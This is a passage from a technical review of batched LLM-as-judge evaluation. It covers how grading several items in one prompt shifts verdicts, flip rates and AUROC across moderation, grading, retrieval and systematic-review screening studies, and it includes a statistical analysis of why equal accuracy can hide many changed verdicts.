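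The study also used the verdicts as rewards to train the two small models that wrote the answers. For each question, a model wrote eight answers and learned from the differences between their rewards. Models trained on batched verdicts scored higher in 6 of 16 comparisons and lower in 10. If batching made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter model as both writer and judge, the comparisons split two to two.

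Training held up fairly well even where batching badly damaged the rewards. When Qwen2.5-3B judged scientific answers written by Qwen3-1.7B, batching increased the share of questions on which all eight answers received the same reward, from 2.6% to 33.8%. Qwen3-1.7B can learn nothing from such questions. Its score still fell only from 0.516 to 0.494 on one science test and from 0.558 to 0.547 on the other. A model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded these tests too.

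### What carries over to batches of separate items

None of these losses is evidence that one answer affects the verdict on another, because each prompt contained only one answer. For the same reason, the stable accuracy that Rao and Callison-Burch found does not show that separate answers can safely share a prompt.

Divided work can occur in both settings, since a batch of 25 student answers also requires 25 decisions in one reply. Pipal and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they asked for 25 labels per tweet, so the number of decisions can matter even for short texts. But in a coding record, the evidence for each of five criteria may be anywhere in 49,000 tokens, whereas the evidence for a student's grade is in one labelled place and may be a single sentence. Divided work should therefore reduce accuracy much less for a batch of five short answers than for five criteria on a coding record.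 With separate items, the judge can also attach a verdict to the wrong text, which cannot happen when there is only one.

Adding items to a batch increases both the number of decisions and the amount of unrelated text, so when accuracy falls with batch size, we can't tell whether divided work or cross-sample interference is responsible. Changing the other items while keeping the batch size fixed comes closer to separating the two. Qwen3-4B graded 25 answers in each of batches A and C, but it gave the answer about the range of tolerance a different grade in each batch, which the number of decisions alone cannot explain.

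## Studies in which judging items together improves agreement

Other items in the prompt can also help a judge by giving it something to compare an item with. Suppose people rate two texts 2.2 and 1.8 on a three-point scale. A judge that scores each text alone may give both a 2, because both fit that description. With both in one prompt, it can identify the better one. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) use this example in *BatchEval* to argue that a judge should score texts in batches, comparing them with each other as well as with the written scale.

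*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges tend to rate generously when they see one response at a time, because most responses look good in isolation, so many of the ratings tied. When judges rated the same response repeatedly, at least one in five ratings differed from the most common rating for that response.

### How BatchEval works

Yuan and colleagues list three weaknesses of scoring one text at a time. The judge has only the written criterion to go on, so it depends heavily on how the criterion is worded. The scores cluster on a few values, so a small change to the texts, such as a synonym or a missing word, can alter the ranking. Averaging repeated scores helps little, because every run uses the same prompt and the scores barely vary.

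The point about averaging follows from an identity. If s̄ is the average of N scores for a text and y is the human score, then

$$(\bar{s}-y)^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\bar{s})^2.$$

The squared error of the average score equals the average squared error of the individual scores minus their variance. If the human score is 2, scores of 1 and 3 average to the right answer, while two scores of 3 leave an error of 1. Variation among the scores only helps if the individual scores stay about as accurate, because pure noise increases their average squared error at least as much as their variance.

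BatchEval tries to get both accurate and varied scores:

1. Divide the texts at random into batches of ten.
2. Put each batch in a prompt with the task and the criterion, and tell the model to compare the texts. The model first writes a short analysis of every text and then scores them all, using decimals if it likes.
3. Sort all the texts by score, cut the list into ten bands, and build each new batch from one text per band, so that every batch runs from weak to strong.
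4. Repeat for five rounds in total and average the five scores for each text.

The table compares this with a baseline that analyses and scores one text per prompt and averages 20 runs. The judge is the 2023 version of GPT-4, and the figures are Pearson correlations averaged over several criteria, such as coherence.

| Texts | One per prompt, 20 runs | BatchEval, 5 rounds | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|
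| Chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) | 0.682 | 0.752 | $0.069 → $0.053 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.703 | 0.750 | $0.079 → $0.031 |
| Stories (HANNA) | 0.529 | 0.589 | $0.084 → $0.054 |

BatchEval also did better on a fourth set, news summaries, but the published averages for that set do not match the individual figures. On the dialogues, the gain was 0.033 with Llama-2-70B and only 0.010 with GPT-3.5-turbo. The lower cost comes partly from using five runs instead of 20, so a user who currently scores each text once would not see the same saving.

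The evidence is stronger for some of the three weaknesses than for others. When Yuan and colleagues replaced 5% of the words in the dialogues with synonyms and deleted another 5%, the baseline's correlation fell by 0.109 and BatchEval's by only 0.003. The methods differed less when they reworded the instructions. The correlation on each criterion changed by an average of about 0.018 for the baseline and 0.012 for BatchEval, in a test with one rewording and four criteria.

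Agreement depended heavily on which texts were batched together. On the chatbot replies, the correlation was 0.752 with batches that mixed weak and strong texts, 0.731 with random batches and 0.671 with batches of similar texts. Only the last was below the one-text baseline. The texts, batch size and number of rounds were the same in all three cases, so the differences are also evidence of cross-sample interference. In batches of similar texts, the model tended to score the whole batch further above or below those texts' usual scores. In a batch of weak texts, for example, the judge has no strong text for comparison.

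### Neighbours or averaging?

The baseline had four times as many runs as BatchEval, so extra averaging can't explain BatchEval's lead. But the two methods used different prompts, and BatchEval allowed decimals. Running BatchEval itself on the 125 dialogues, with 1, 2, 5 and 10 per prompt and the same number of rounds, gives a cleaner comparison. Going from one dialogue per prompt to a small batch raised the correlation, even with a single round. A single round involves no averaging, so that gain must come from batching, although the single-dialogue runs may have been at a disadvantage if their prompt still told the model to compare texts. Larger batches generally lowered the correlation again.

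In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) independently tested BatchEval on three programming tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge and 150 responses per task. They compared it with a single run per response and with G-Eval, an older method that judges each response alone and averages the scores from 20 runs.

| Task | Alone, one run | Alone, 20 runs (G-Eval) | Batches of ten, five rounds (BatchEval) |
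|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Writing code | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Summarising code | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

On the code-writing task, averaging scores from prompts that contained only one response achieved the same gain as BatchEval. The other differences are small enough that, with 150 responses, they could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues call the improvements marginal and recommend a single run with a large model as a cheaper alternative.

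### Fifteen scores for every passage

*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects best. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro scored from 0 to 3 how well passages answered a search query. The study used two public collections, TREC DL-19 and TREC Covid, and a private set of 100 legal queries. Every method averaged the same number of scores per passage, which the study varied from 1 to 15.

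The following table shows their results for 30 passages per query, averaged over the three models and three collections. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, which is high when relevant passages score above irrelevant ones.

| Passages per call | One score each | 15 scores each, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.3 | 49.1 |
| 10, same groups and order every time | 41.3 | 49.9 |
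| 10, same groups, new order every time | 41.3 | 54.4 |
| 10, new groups and order every time | 41.6 | 56.0 |

With one score per passage, batching lowered the average slightly. With 15 scores per passage, the regrouped batches did better than single passages in all nine combinations of model and collection, by 2 to 14 points. But when the model scored the same batch 15 times, the results were hardly better than with single passages. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from varying the context between runs, and most of it came from changing the order. Yuan and colleagues likewise report, in an earlier version of their paper, that averaging repeated scores from one fixed set of batches did not work well.

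Reshuffling helps partly by removing an error that batching introduced. In a fixed order, the passages at the start of each batch tended to get higher scores, and repeating the call did not correct this. Removing that error cannot explain the whole benefit, because reshuffled batches also beat passages judged singly, which are not subject to it. Averaging across reshuffled batches may also help by breaking ties. If a judge gives two passages a 2 in every run, they are still tied after 15 runs, but changing the context can change their scores and produce different averages.

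The same pattern appeared when Korikov and colleagues used the scores to rank passages. They measured NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten. On the legal queries, with 90 passages each, going from 1 score per passage to 15 raised GPT-4o's NDCG@10 from 44.9% to 46.8% with single passages and from 43.8% to 51.3% with regrouped batches of 30. Collecting 15 scores per passage took 1,350 calls per query with single passages but only 45 with batches. That is fewer than the 90 calls needed to score each passage once on its own, although the model still processed every passage 15 times. Putting all 90 passages in every prompt and reshuffling them between runs gave only 45.1%.

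### A second answer to the same question

Seeing another response helped much more, without any averaging, when both responses answered the same question. In *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), eight models graded chatbot responses from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and tone, in 47 language varieties. The models graded each response either alone or together with another response to the same prompt, and with or without a detailed written rubric. The table gives macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the five grades), averaged over the eight models.

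| Responses per call | Grade labels only | Detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 | 26.5 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 35.9 |

Adding only a second response to the prompt helped more than adding only a rubric. With both responses in the prompt, the rubric added less than a point. The second response also helped all eight models more than three graded examples did, even though the prompt didn't include its grade.

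However, the human raters had also seen both responses together, so their grades may partly reflect a comparison between the two. A judge that also sees both would then match those grades better even if its own grades were no better as measures of absolute quality. The result is also weak evidence about batches of unrelated items, because a second response to the same prompt can show what the first one left out, which a response to a different prompt usually can't.

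Unrelated items in the same batch can still help a judge spread out its scores. Xie and Alanwar had four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters rate the harm in social-media comments. AUROC was 0.011 to 0.057 higher when the models rated comments in batches of 25 than when they rated them one at a time. Many comments rated one at a time had received the same score, and those ties lowered AUROC. The improvement in topic labels that Pipal and colleagues saw in larger batches may have a similar cause.

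### Relative and absolute judgements

Whether a judge should take the other items in a batch into account depends on what the verdict is for. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) distinguishes absolute feedback, which scores one response on a fixed scale, from relative feedback, which compares responses with each other. In batched prompting, the judge is asked for absolute verdicts but has everything it needs to make relative ones. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), separate scores suit tasks in which each candidate needs a specific score, and comparisons suit tasks in which relative quality matters more.

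Ranking passages for one query depends only on their relative scores, so if a judge sees all the passages in one prompt and scores each half a point too high, the order stays the same. The same is true of choosing the best of several answers to a question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 choose between two responses to the same prompt, for 7,000 pairs. When GPT-5 scored the responses separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when it compared them directly. Choosing by separate scores achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and direct comparison achieved 61.2%. Among the pairs with tied scores where the reference labels favoured one response, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often tell apart responses it had scored equally. Some of the pairs included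 a deliberately unhelpful response, which makes both methods look better. The advantage of direct comparison was also not consistent when Landesberg tested choices among four responses on a limited budget.

Direct comparison can also exaggerate differences that should not count. Tripathi and colleagues made a judge's less preferred response more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then switched its preference to that response in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored the responses separately. When responses followed the instructions equally well, they tied 85–93% of the time under separate scoring but only 2–7% of the time in direct comparisons. Almost always picking a winner is misleading when neither response is better, although it is useful when one is. The order of the responses can also change the judgement. When Wang and colleagues swapped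 the two responses in a pair, GPT-4o gave the same judgement for only 13% of the code translations.

Grading the student's answer about the range of tolerance is an absolute task, because the reference answer sets the standard. If the judge marks the student down because the rest of the batch is stronger, the grade depends on which answers happened to share the prompt. This would be unfair to the student even if batching raised agreement with human grades across the whole class. Content moderation raises the same problem, since the decision to remove a comment should not depend on what else was in the queue.

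Averaging over many batches reduces the effect of chance, but it does not recover the verdict the judge would give the item alone. On grading and harm tasks, Xie and Alanwar found that the majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed from the single-item verdict on 8.4–17.8% of decisions. For an absolute task, a user can instead provide a standard of comparison by putting the same graded examples in every prompt. Whitehouse and colleagues found that three examples raised macro-F1 by 1 to 8 points when the judge graded one response at a time. Showing the judge a second response raised it by 6 to 12 points, but each grade could then depend on the other response.

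## Counting the verdicts that change when the batch changes

Three studies from August to October 2026 compared verdicts on the same items in different contexts and counted how many changed. The items were comments and student answers, papers for literature reviews, and search results.

### Two thousand items in three random partitions

Xie and Alanwar ran the largest comparison of this kind, using three tasks with 2,000 items each. On the harm task, the judge rated social-media comments from 0 (safe) to 4 (dangerous), and a rating of 2 (insults or harassment aimed at a person) or higher flagged the comment. On the grading task, it marked SciEntsBank answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and only "correct" counted as a yes. On the third task, it guessed how many stars a Yelp reviewer had given, and four or more counted as a yes.

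Each judge evaluated every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. To measure the baseline flip rate, Xie and Alanwar kept the batches and item order from one of these divisions and renamed the item labels, reworded the instruction, or generated the replies one prompt at a time.

The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed between two random partitions, with the largest of the three baseline flip rates in brackets. The four larger models did not do the star task.

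| Judge | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 (4.6) | 12.9 (4.7) | 3.9 (2.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 (6.2) | 11.7 (4.6) | 3.6 (1.7) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0 (4.4) | 10.7 (4.2) | 2.9 (1.4) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7 (5.9) | 21.7 (8.4) | 3.5 (2.1) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2 (6.5) | 15.6 (8.0) | 2.9 (1.3) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 (3.8) | 9.1 (2.8) | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 (5.5) | 10.3 (4.7) | – |
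| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 (2.6) | 5.9 (1.8) | – |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1 (3.2) | 10.6 (4.3) | – |

On harm and grading, a new partition changed about one decision in seven for the five smaller models and one in ten for the four larger ones. The flip rate was at least twice the baseline in nearly every case, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference was about 3 percentage points or more for every model. With the reworded instruction in both partitions, 6% to 21% of decisions still changed, so the result does not depend on one particular wording.

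The two partitions differed only in each item's neighbours, their order and the item's own position. Reordering the same 25 items, without replacing any, was enough to change 10–21% of the smaller models' decisions.

Star ratings were much more stable. A new partition changed the written rating for 16–21% of reviews, but about four in five of those changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold. The task was also easier. The judges' ratings had an AUROC of 0.96 against the true stars, compared with 0.72–0.83 on the other two tasks, and few reviews were close calls.

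For the smaller models, grading in batches of 25 changed 11–20% of the single-item decisions on harm and grading, and 5–6% on stars. On stars, four of the five models had batched verdicts that differed from their single-item verdicts clearly more often than they differed between two batches. Random scatter alone would not produce that pattern, so batching must also push some verdicts consistently in one direction.

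### A third fewer flags with a slightly better AUROC

Gemma-4-E4B on the harm task is the clearest case of batching shifting verdicts consistently in one direction. It flagged about 980 of the 2,000 comments (49%) when it rated them alone and about 620 (31%) when it rated them in batches. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835. Someone who validated the batched judge by AUROC would have approved it, even though it flagged more than a third fewer comments at the same threshold.

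Granite likewise went from 59% to 43%, and the share of comments flagged by three of the four larger models fell by 9 to 17 percentage points in batches. Xie and Alanwar also cite a study by Matter and colleagues in which GPT-4 labelled speech as violent less often in larger batches. But GLM-4-9B flagged 48% of comments either way, even though batching changed 16% of its individual decisions, which can't be seen from the number of flags alone.

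The smaller models' changes in AUROC on harm and grading ranged from −0.033 to +0.010. Changes this small would pass most validation checks, as would the small accuracy losses that Pipal and colleagues found for most of their models. But in six of the ten combinations of model and task, the change was larger than a different sample of items would be expected to produce, so batching did have a slight effect on AUROC. On grading, rank agreement with the three-level human grades fell more noticeably, by up to 0.10.

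The shift can also differ between groups of people. In an earlier run on 2,000 random comments, Gemma-4-E4B flagged 58% of the comments that targeted a race when it rated them alone, and 35% when it rated them in batches. GLM-4-9B, which had similar overall accuracy, moved in the opposite direction on the same comments, from 49% to 55%. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because about 650 comments targeted a race and Xie and Alanwar give no intervals.

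### Smaller batches, confident verdicts and larger models

Smaller batches helped less than one might expect. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions on harm and grading differed from single-item grading, compared with 12–23% with 50 items. Most of the change therefore comes from adding the first few other items to the prompt, and going from 25 items to five gives up much of the saving from batching for a modest gain in stability.

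Another possible precaution is to batch only the items on which the judge is confident. Xie and Alanwar called a judge unsure about an item if it gave "yes" a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 when judging the item alone. Verdicts on unsure items flipped between partitions 14–38% of the time. Verdicts on confident items flipped less often, but still 6–21% of the time.

The share of items that count as unsure also varies, from 2.4% to 47.8% depending on the model and task. At the low end, removing the unsure items would barely lower the flip rate. Even if 38% of them flipped, they would account for less than 1 of the 11 or more percentage points in that judge's flip rate. The verdict on the student's answer about the range of tolerance is one that flipped even though the judge was confident.

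Among the three sizes of Qwen3 run on random comments, the larger models were less sensitive to cosmetic changes but not clearly less sensitive to batching. The table shows how many single-item decisions changed when the researchers renamed the item label or put the comment in a batch of 25.

| Judge | Renamed label | Batch of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.2% | 12.9% |
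| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 12.8% |

Batching changed 24% of the smallest model's decisions, but so did renaming a label, so the figure reflects the judge's fragility more than the influence of the other items in the prompt. From 4 to 8 billion parameters, the effect of renaming fell by two thirds, while the effect of batching stayed the same. On the main harm sample, batching changed 12.0% of Qwen3-14B's single-item decisions and 17.0% of Qwen3-32B's.

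The larger Gemma and GLM models had lower flip rates than the smaller models in the same families. Xie and Alanwar do not claim a trend with size, because they tested only one larger model in each family and used a different prompt format for Gemma-4-31B. None of their models is close to the strongest commercial models, so it is unknown how often the verdicts of those models would change on these tasks.

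### A commercial model and Chinese comments

Xie and Alanwar first noticed the effect in a moderation system for Chinese video comments that sent 16 comments per request to a closed model, Jev 1.13. On two public test sets, COLD and ToxiCN, switching from one comment per request to 16 changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions and lowered AUROC by 0.018 and 0.004. Running the same batches twice changed only 1.7% and 1.5% of decisions.

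They also regrouped the comments by topic while keeping 16 per request. This changed 6.7% of decisions on COLD and 8.7% on ToxiCN, compared with 5.8% and 7.1% for a reworded rubric. The differences are small, at 0.9 and 1.6 points, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one with the open models. However, Jev answers for each comment separately after reading the shared text, so it has no earlier verdicts of its own to copy or react to. The other comments' texts, their order or the comment's position must therefore be enough to change a decision.

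### Criteria set before the experiment

Xie and Alanwar set three pass-or-fail criteria before the main runs, which makes it easier to see where the evidence fell short of their expectations.

The researchers had started with the harm task, so they judged generality by the two tasks they added, grading and stars. On each, at least three of the five models had to have a flip rate above the largest baseline, with the lower end of the interval at 2 points or more. All five models met this criterion on grading, but none did on stars, where the lower ends were between 0.6 and 1.3 points. They therefore limit their claim to judgements with real ambiguity.

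The criterion for a membership effect was evidence that verdicts depend on which items share the prompt, apart from their order and position, on at least two tasks for each of at least three models. The experiment met this criterion as written, but the formula gave too much weight to the first position in a batch, where verdicts are the most stable. With correct weights, only one model passed on two tasks. A more precise estimate that used additional items brought the number back to three. Xie and Alanwar call the result borderline, although a later experiment with more orderings found a membership effect in all ten combinations of model and task.

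The criterion for mechanism applied to experiments in which the researchers edited a judge's reply partway through. The edits had to change at least 3% of decisions, and they changed far more. When the researchers edited nothing, the procedure also had to reproduce the judge's original verdicts, except where two grades were nearly tied. It did so only approximately. On harm and grading, 10 of the 50 failures to reproduce a verdict did not involve near-ties.

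### Screening papers for literature reviews

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* also reports a shift in one direction as its main finding, here in decisions about whether a paper belongs in a literature review. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida had Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini screen 6,642 papers from five software engineering reviews. Each model judged every paper alone and in a batch of 20. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

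The table shows the net shift, which is the percentage of papers that moved from "exclude" to "include" minus the percentage that moved the other way.

| Subject of the review | Papers | Relevant | Net shift, Llama | Net shift, GPT-5-mini | Change in F2, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 1,812 | 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 | −0.092 |
| Quality of code comments | 2,048 | 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 | +0.096 |
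| Detecting badly structured code | 1,527 | 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 | −0.034 |
| Certifying safety-critical machine learning | 955 | 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 | +0.043 |
| Merging software models | 300 | 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 | −0.101 |

Batching made Llama include more papers in the four reviews with few relevant papers, but it made both models include fewer in the one review where about half the papers were relevant. In that review, Llama's flip rate of 26.7% and net shift of −25.3 points mean that nearly all its changes went in the same direction, with about 78 of the 300 papers moving to "exclude" and only about 2 to "include".

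Hida and colleagues suggest that a model that sees 20 papers together may move towards including a middling share of them, whatever the true share is. That would explain why the direction reverses, and it resembles how Gemini's labels shifted in the survey answers that Gunes and colleagues studied. But the evidence for the reversal comes from a single review, which is the smallest of the five and has its own criteria. GPT-5-mini hardly shifted in the three reviews with the fewest relevant papers. Telling the models the true share of relevant papers did not correct the shift in the balanced review.

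Llama's F2 rose for the review of code comments although 85 decisions became worse and only 29 better. According to the published counts, Llama newly included 101 papers in batches, of which 29 were relevant and 72 were not. The other 13 changes for the worse must have been relevant papers that it newly excluded. On balance, it found 16 more of the 71 relevant papers but left reviewers 72 more irrelevant ones to read, and F2 rose because it gives recall more weight. Many reviewers would accept that tradeoff, since reading an irrelevant abstract takes a minute and a missed study may never turn up again. Counting better and worse decisions treats both kinds of error as equal, so it can be as misleading as the overall score. But someone who looked only at F2 would not learn that 13 relevant papers had dropped out.

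### What the screening study cannot separate

This comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the comparison between two random partitions does, because going from 1 paper to 20 also changes the number of decisions in a reply. Hida and colleagues grouped the papers into batches in only one way and ran each condition once.

Without repeated runs, there is no direct measure of the baseline. The added sentence about the share of relevant papers gives a rough substitute, because it changed the prompt only slightly. It changed none of Llama's 6,642 batched decisions and at most 2.3% of its single-paper decisions in any review, far less than batching did. For GPT-5-mini, the same sentence changed 0.9–9.3% of batched decisions, not far from the 1.3–14.0% that changed with batching. Much of GPT-5-mini's flip rate may therefore come from general sensitivity to the prompt or variation between runs.

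That variation can be large in this kind of work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which shares two authors with the batching study, ran each model five times at temperature zero, a setting meant to make the output repeatable. Runs of the same model could still differ about as much as runs of different models. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) notes that two runs can have similar recall even if the model did not put the same papers in the same category.

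### Search results that pass or fail a cutoff

Verdicts can also change when the judge never writes a label. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) had models score 100 passages for each search query, in five prompts of 20, and a filter then kept every passage above a cutoff. They calculated each score from the probabilities the model gave to the grades 0 to 3. They also filled every slot in the reply with the same placeholder grade, so the model's earlier verdicts could not affect later ones.

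They then shuffled the 100 passages ten times, dividing them among the prompts after each shuffle. This gave most passages new neighbours as well as a new position, much as a new random partition would. They measured the overlap between two orders by dividing the number of passages kept under both by the number kept under at least one. If ten passages are kept under each order and eight of them are the same, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67.

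Five scorers, all versions of Qwen3-4B with different training, had almost the same ranking quality, with an average NDCG@10 between 0.449 and 0.459 over 18 collections of queries. The average overlap between the sets of passages they kept under different orders ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. For sets of equal size, a new order therefore replaced about 21% of the kept passages for the least stable scorer and about 9% for the most stable one. When the most stable scorer was rerun in the same order, the overlap was 0.985, so numerical noise explains little of the change.

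The scorers with the best rankings were often not the most stable. Frohmann and colleagues compared seven systems of similar quality, and on 11 of the 18 collections, the system with the highest NDCG@10 did not have the highest overlap. GPT-5.4 had the best average ranking quality, at 0.468, but its overlap was only 0.71. Part of that instability is noise that occurs even when the prompt stays the same. In a check on three queries, 96.3% of GPT-5.4's grades matched when it scored the same prompt again.

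NDCG@10 misses these changes because it depends only on the order of the top ten passages, and two passages of similar relevance can trade places with almost no effect on it. The filter depends on the scores, so a small score change near the cutoff can add or remove a passage. The changes mostly affected borderline passages. About 22% of the passages that only one order kept were relevant, compared with 44% of those that both orders kept.

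The order mattered even more when an untrained Qwen3-4B had to choose the best of four to eight responses to a prompt. On 65% of prompts, its choice matched the reference answer in some of ten orders but not in others. This figure is not comparable with the flip rates above, because a prompt counts if even one of its ten results differs. But it does mean that when people train another model on such choices, the order of the responses often determines whether the label is right.

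### When the batched verdict is the better one

When batching changes a verdict, the new verdict may be the correct one. Xie and Alanwar tested this by taking each item's majority verdict across fifteen random batches and looking only at items where it differed from the single-item verdict. The verdicts are yes-or-no, so exactly one of the two matches the human label. On these items, the batched majority was right more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task, and 83% of the time in one of those four. In the other six, the single-item verdict was right at least as often as the batched majority.

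Single-item verdicts are not ground truth either. Rewording the instruction changed 3–8% of the smaller models' single-item decisions on harm and grading. Xie and Alanwar also adjusted the batched thresholds to give as many positive decisions as single-item grading, then compared each kind of verdict with the majority verdict from thirteen batches. The single-item verdict differed from the majority on 10.4% of items, and the verdict from one further batch differed on 11.0%. By this measure, a single-item verdict is about as close to the typical batched verdict as one from a random batch.

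This is a good reply to anyone who treats disagreement with single-item grading as an error rate, but a weaker one to concerns about verdicts that flip between two random batches. When two batches give different yes-or-no decisions on the same item, one of them must disagree with the human label, and the user has no reason to expect to get the one that agrees. A teacher who graded the answer about the range of tolerance in only one batch would not know whether that batch was like C, which produced the right grade, or like A or B.

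## Why equal accuracy can hide many changed verdicts

Two runs of a judge can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many items, because a verdict that changes from right to wrong on one item cancels out a verdict that changes from wrong to right on another. The relation between accuracy and these changes, or flips, is exact when verdicts are yes-or-no. Predicting the number of flips also requires a model of how the batch influences the judge.

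### Errors that only one condition makes

Take two conditions, A and B, such as two random partitions of the same items. Let e_A and e_B be the shares of items the judge gets wrong under each, and e_AB the share it gets wrong under both. If the two verdicts on an item differ, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, both are right or both are wrong. The flipped items are therefore the ones with exactly one error, and the flip rate F is

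$$F = (e_A - e_{AB}) + (e_B - e_{AB}) = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}.$$

Suppose the judge is wrong on 25% of items under each condition, and 15% of verdicts flip. Then 0.15 = 0.50 − 2e_AB, so the judge is wrong under both conditions on e_AB = 17.5% of items.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| A wrong | 7.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

Accuracy depends only on the total number of right verdicts, so it stays the same when equal numbers flip in each direction. In this example, going from A to B changes 10% of the right verdicts and 30% of the wrong ones. The higher rate among wrong verdicts is not surprising, because judges tend to make their mistakes on close calls, which also flip most easily.

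The flip rate can't be smaller than the difference between the two error rates or larger than their sum. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy, which may disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of items. Very high accuracy therefore limits how many verdicts can flip. A judge with a 2% error rate in both conditions can flip at most 4% of its verdicts. On harm and grading, though, the judges that Xie and Alanwar tested had error rates of 20–38%, so equal accuracy would have allowed any flip rate from zero to at least 41%. With three or more grades, the formula gives only a minimum, since two wrong grades can also differ from each other.

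The same problem occurs with compressed models, which need less memory than the originals. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression usually changed accuracy by no more than 2%, even though 5% or more of the answers could change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different items right. Across all 145, the median share of items on which one model was right and the other wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. Exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on such a small test, and the comparisons are not a random sample of compressed models, but they do show that newly right and newly wrong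 answers can cancel out in practice.

### A hidden score and a threshold

Xie and Alanwar use a threshold model to work out how many flips to expect. In each context, the judge gives the item a hidden score, and the verdict is "yes" if the score is above a threshold. The score is the item's average over all contexts plus a shift, up or down, from the particular context. Let D be the share of the total score variance that comes from these shifts, which is 0 for a separable judge.

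The hidden score differs from the probability that the model assigns to its verdict. Qwen3-4B judged the student's answer about the range of tolerance "partially correct" in batch A and "correct" in batch C, both with a probability of 1.00. In the threshold model, the answer's score was below the threshold in one batch and above it in the other.

In two random batches, an item keeps its own average but receives two independent pushes, so its two scores have a correlation of 1 − D. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the median, the flip rate is

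$$F = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}.$$

The formula has a geometric explanation. Two normal scores with correlation 1 − D behave like the positions of one random point in a plane, measured along two lines that meet at an angle θ whose cosine is 1 − D. The verdicts differ when the point's position is positive along one line and negative along the other. Such points fill two opposite wedges of angle θ, so the flip rate is 2θ/2π, or θ/π. For small angles, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so θ is about √(2D) and the flip rate is about 0.45√D.

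Flips therefore grow with the square root of the context's variance. If the context supplies 1% of the variance, 4.5% of verdicts flip, and if it supplies 10%, 14.4% flip. This is because the context typically shifts a score by about √D, which can flip only items whose average score is within about that distance of the threshold. Halving the flip rate requires cutting the context's variance to a quarter, so voting over several batches removes flips slowly.

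The same arithmetic applies to exams. Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010), in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, simulated 10,000 candidates who sat the same exam twice. The exam's reliability was 0.9, which corresponds to D = 0.1 and is the minimum that medical educators generally expect for high-stakes exams. The number of passes hardly changed, from 1,565 to 1,578, but 929 candidates (9.3%) passed one sitting and failed the other. This is below 14.4% because the pass mark was well above the median, so fewer candidates scored close to it. Moving the threshold h standard deviations from the mean multiplies the flip rate by about e^(−h²/2). Here h is 1, and the full formula gives 8.6%, slightly below the simulated 9.3%.

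For batched judging, Xie and Alanwar estimate D, the context's share of the variance, at 0.06–0.24 on harm and grading and 0.005–0.008 on star ratings. For Qwen3-4B, D was about 13 times as large on grading as on stars, but the flip rate was only 3.4 times as large. These figures illustrate the square-root law but don't test it, because D was estimated from the flips.

### Why AUROC barely moves

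AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive item scores higher. A small shift in scores can reverse only pairs with similar scores, and the share of such pairs grows in proportion to √D. Nearly as many of these pairs start in the wrong order as in the right one, so most reversals cancel out. The surplus of correctly ordered pairs, as a fraction of these close pairs, also grows in proportion to √D. The net loss in AUROC depends on the product of the two, so it is proportional to D.

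Xie and Alanwar derive this for scores that are normally distributed, with the same spread, within each human category. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. If the AUROC of scores averaged over all contexts is Φ(κ), where κ measures how far apart the two categories are, the AUROC in a single random context is

$$\Phi\!\left(\kappa\sqrt{1-D}\right).$$

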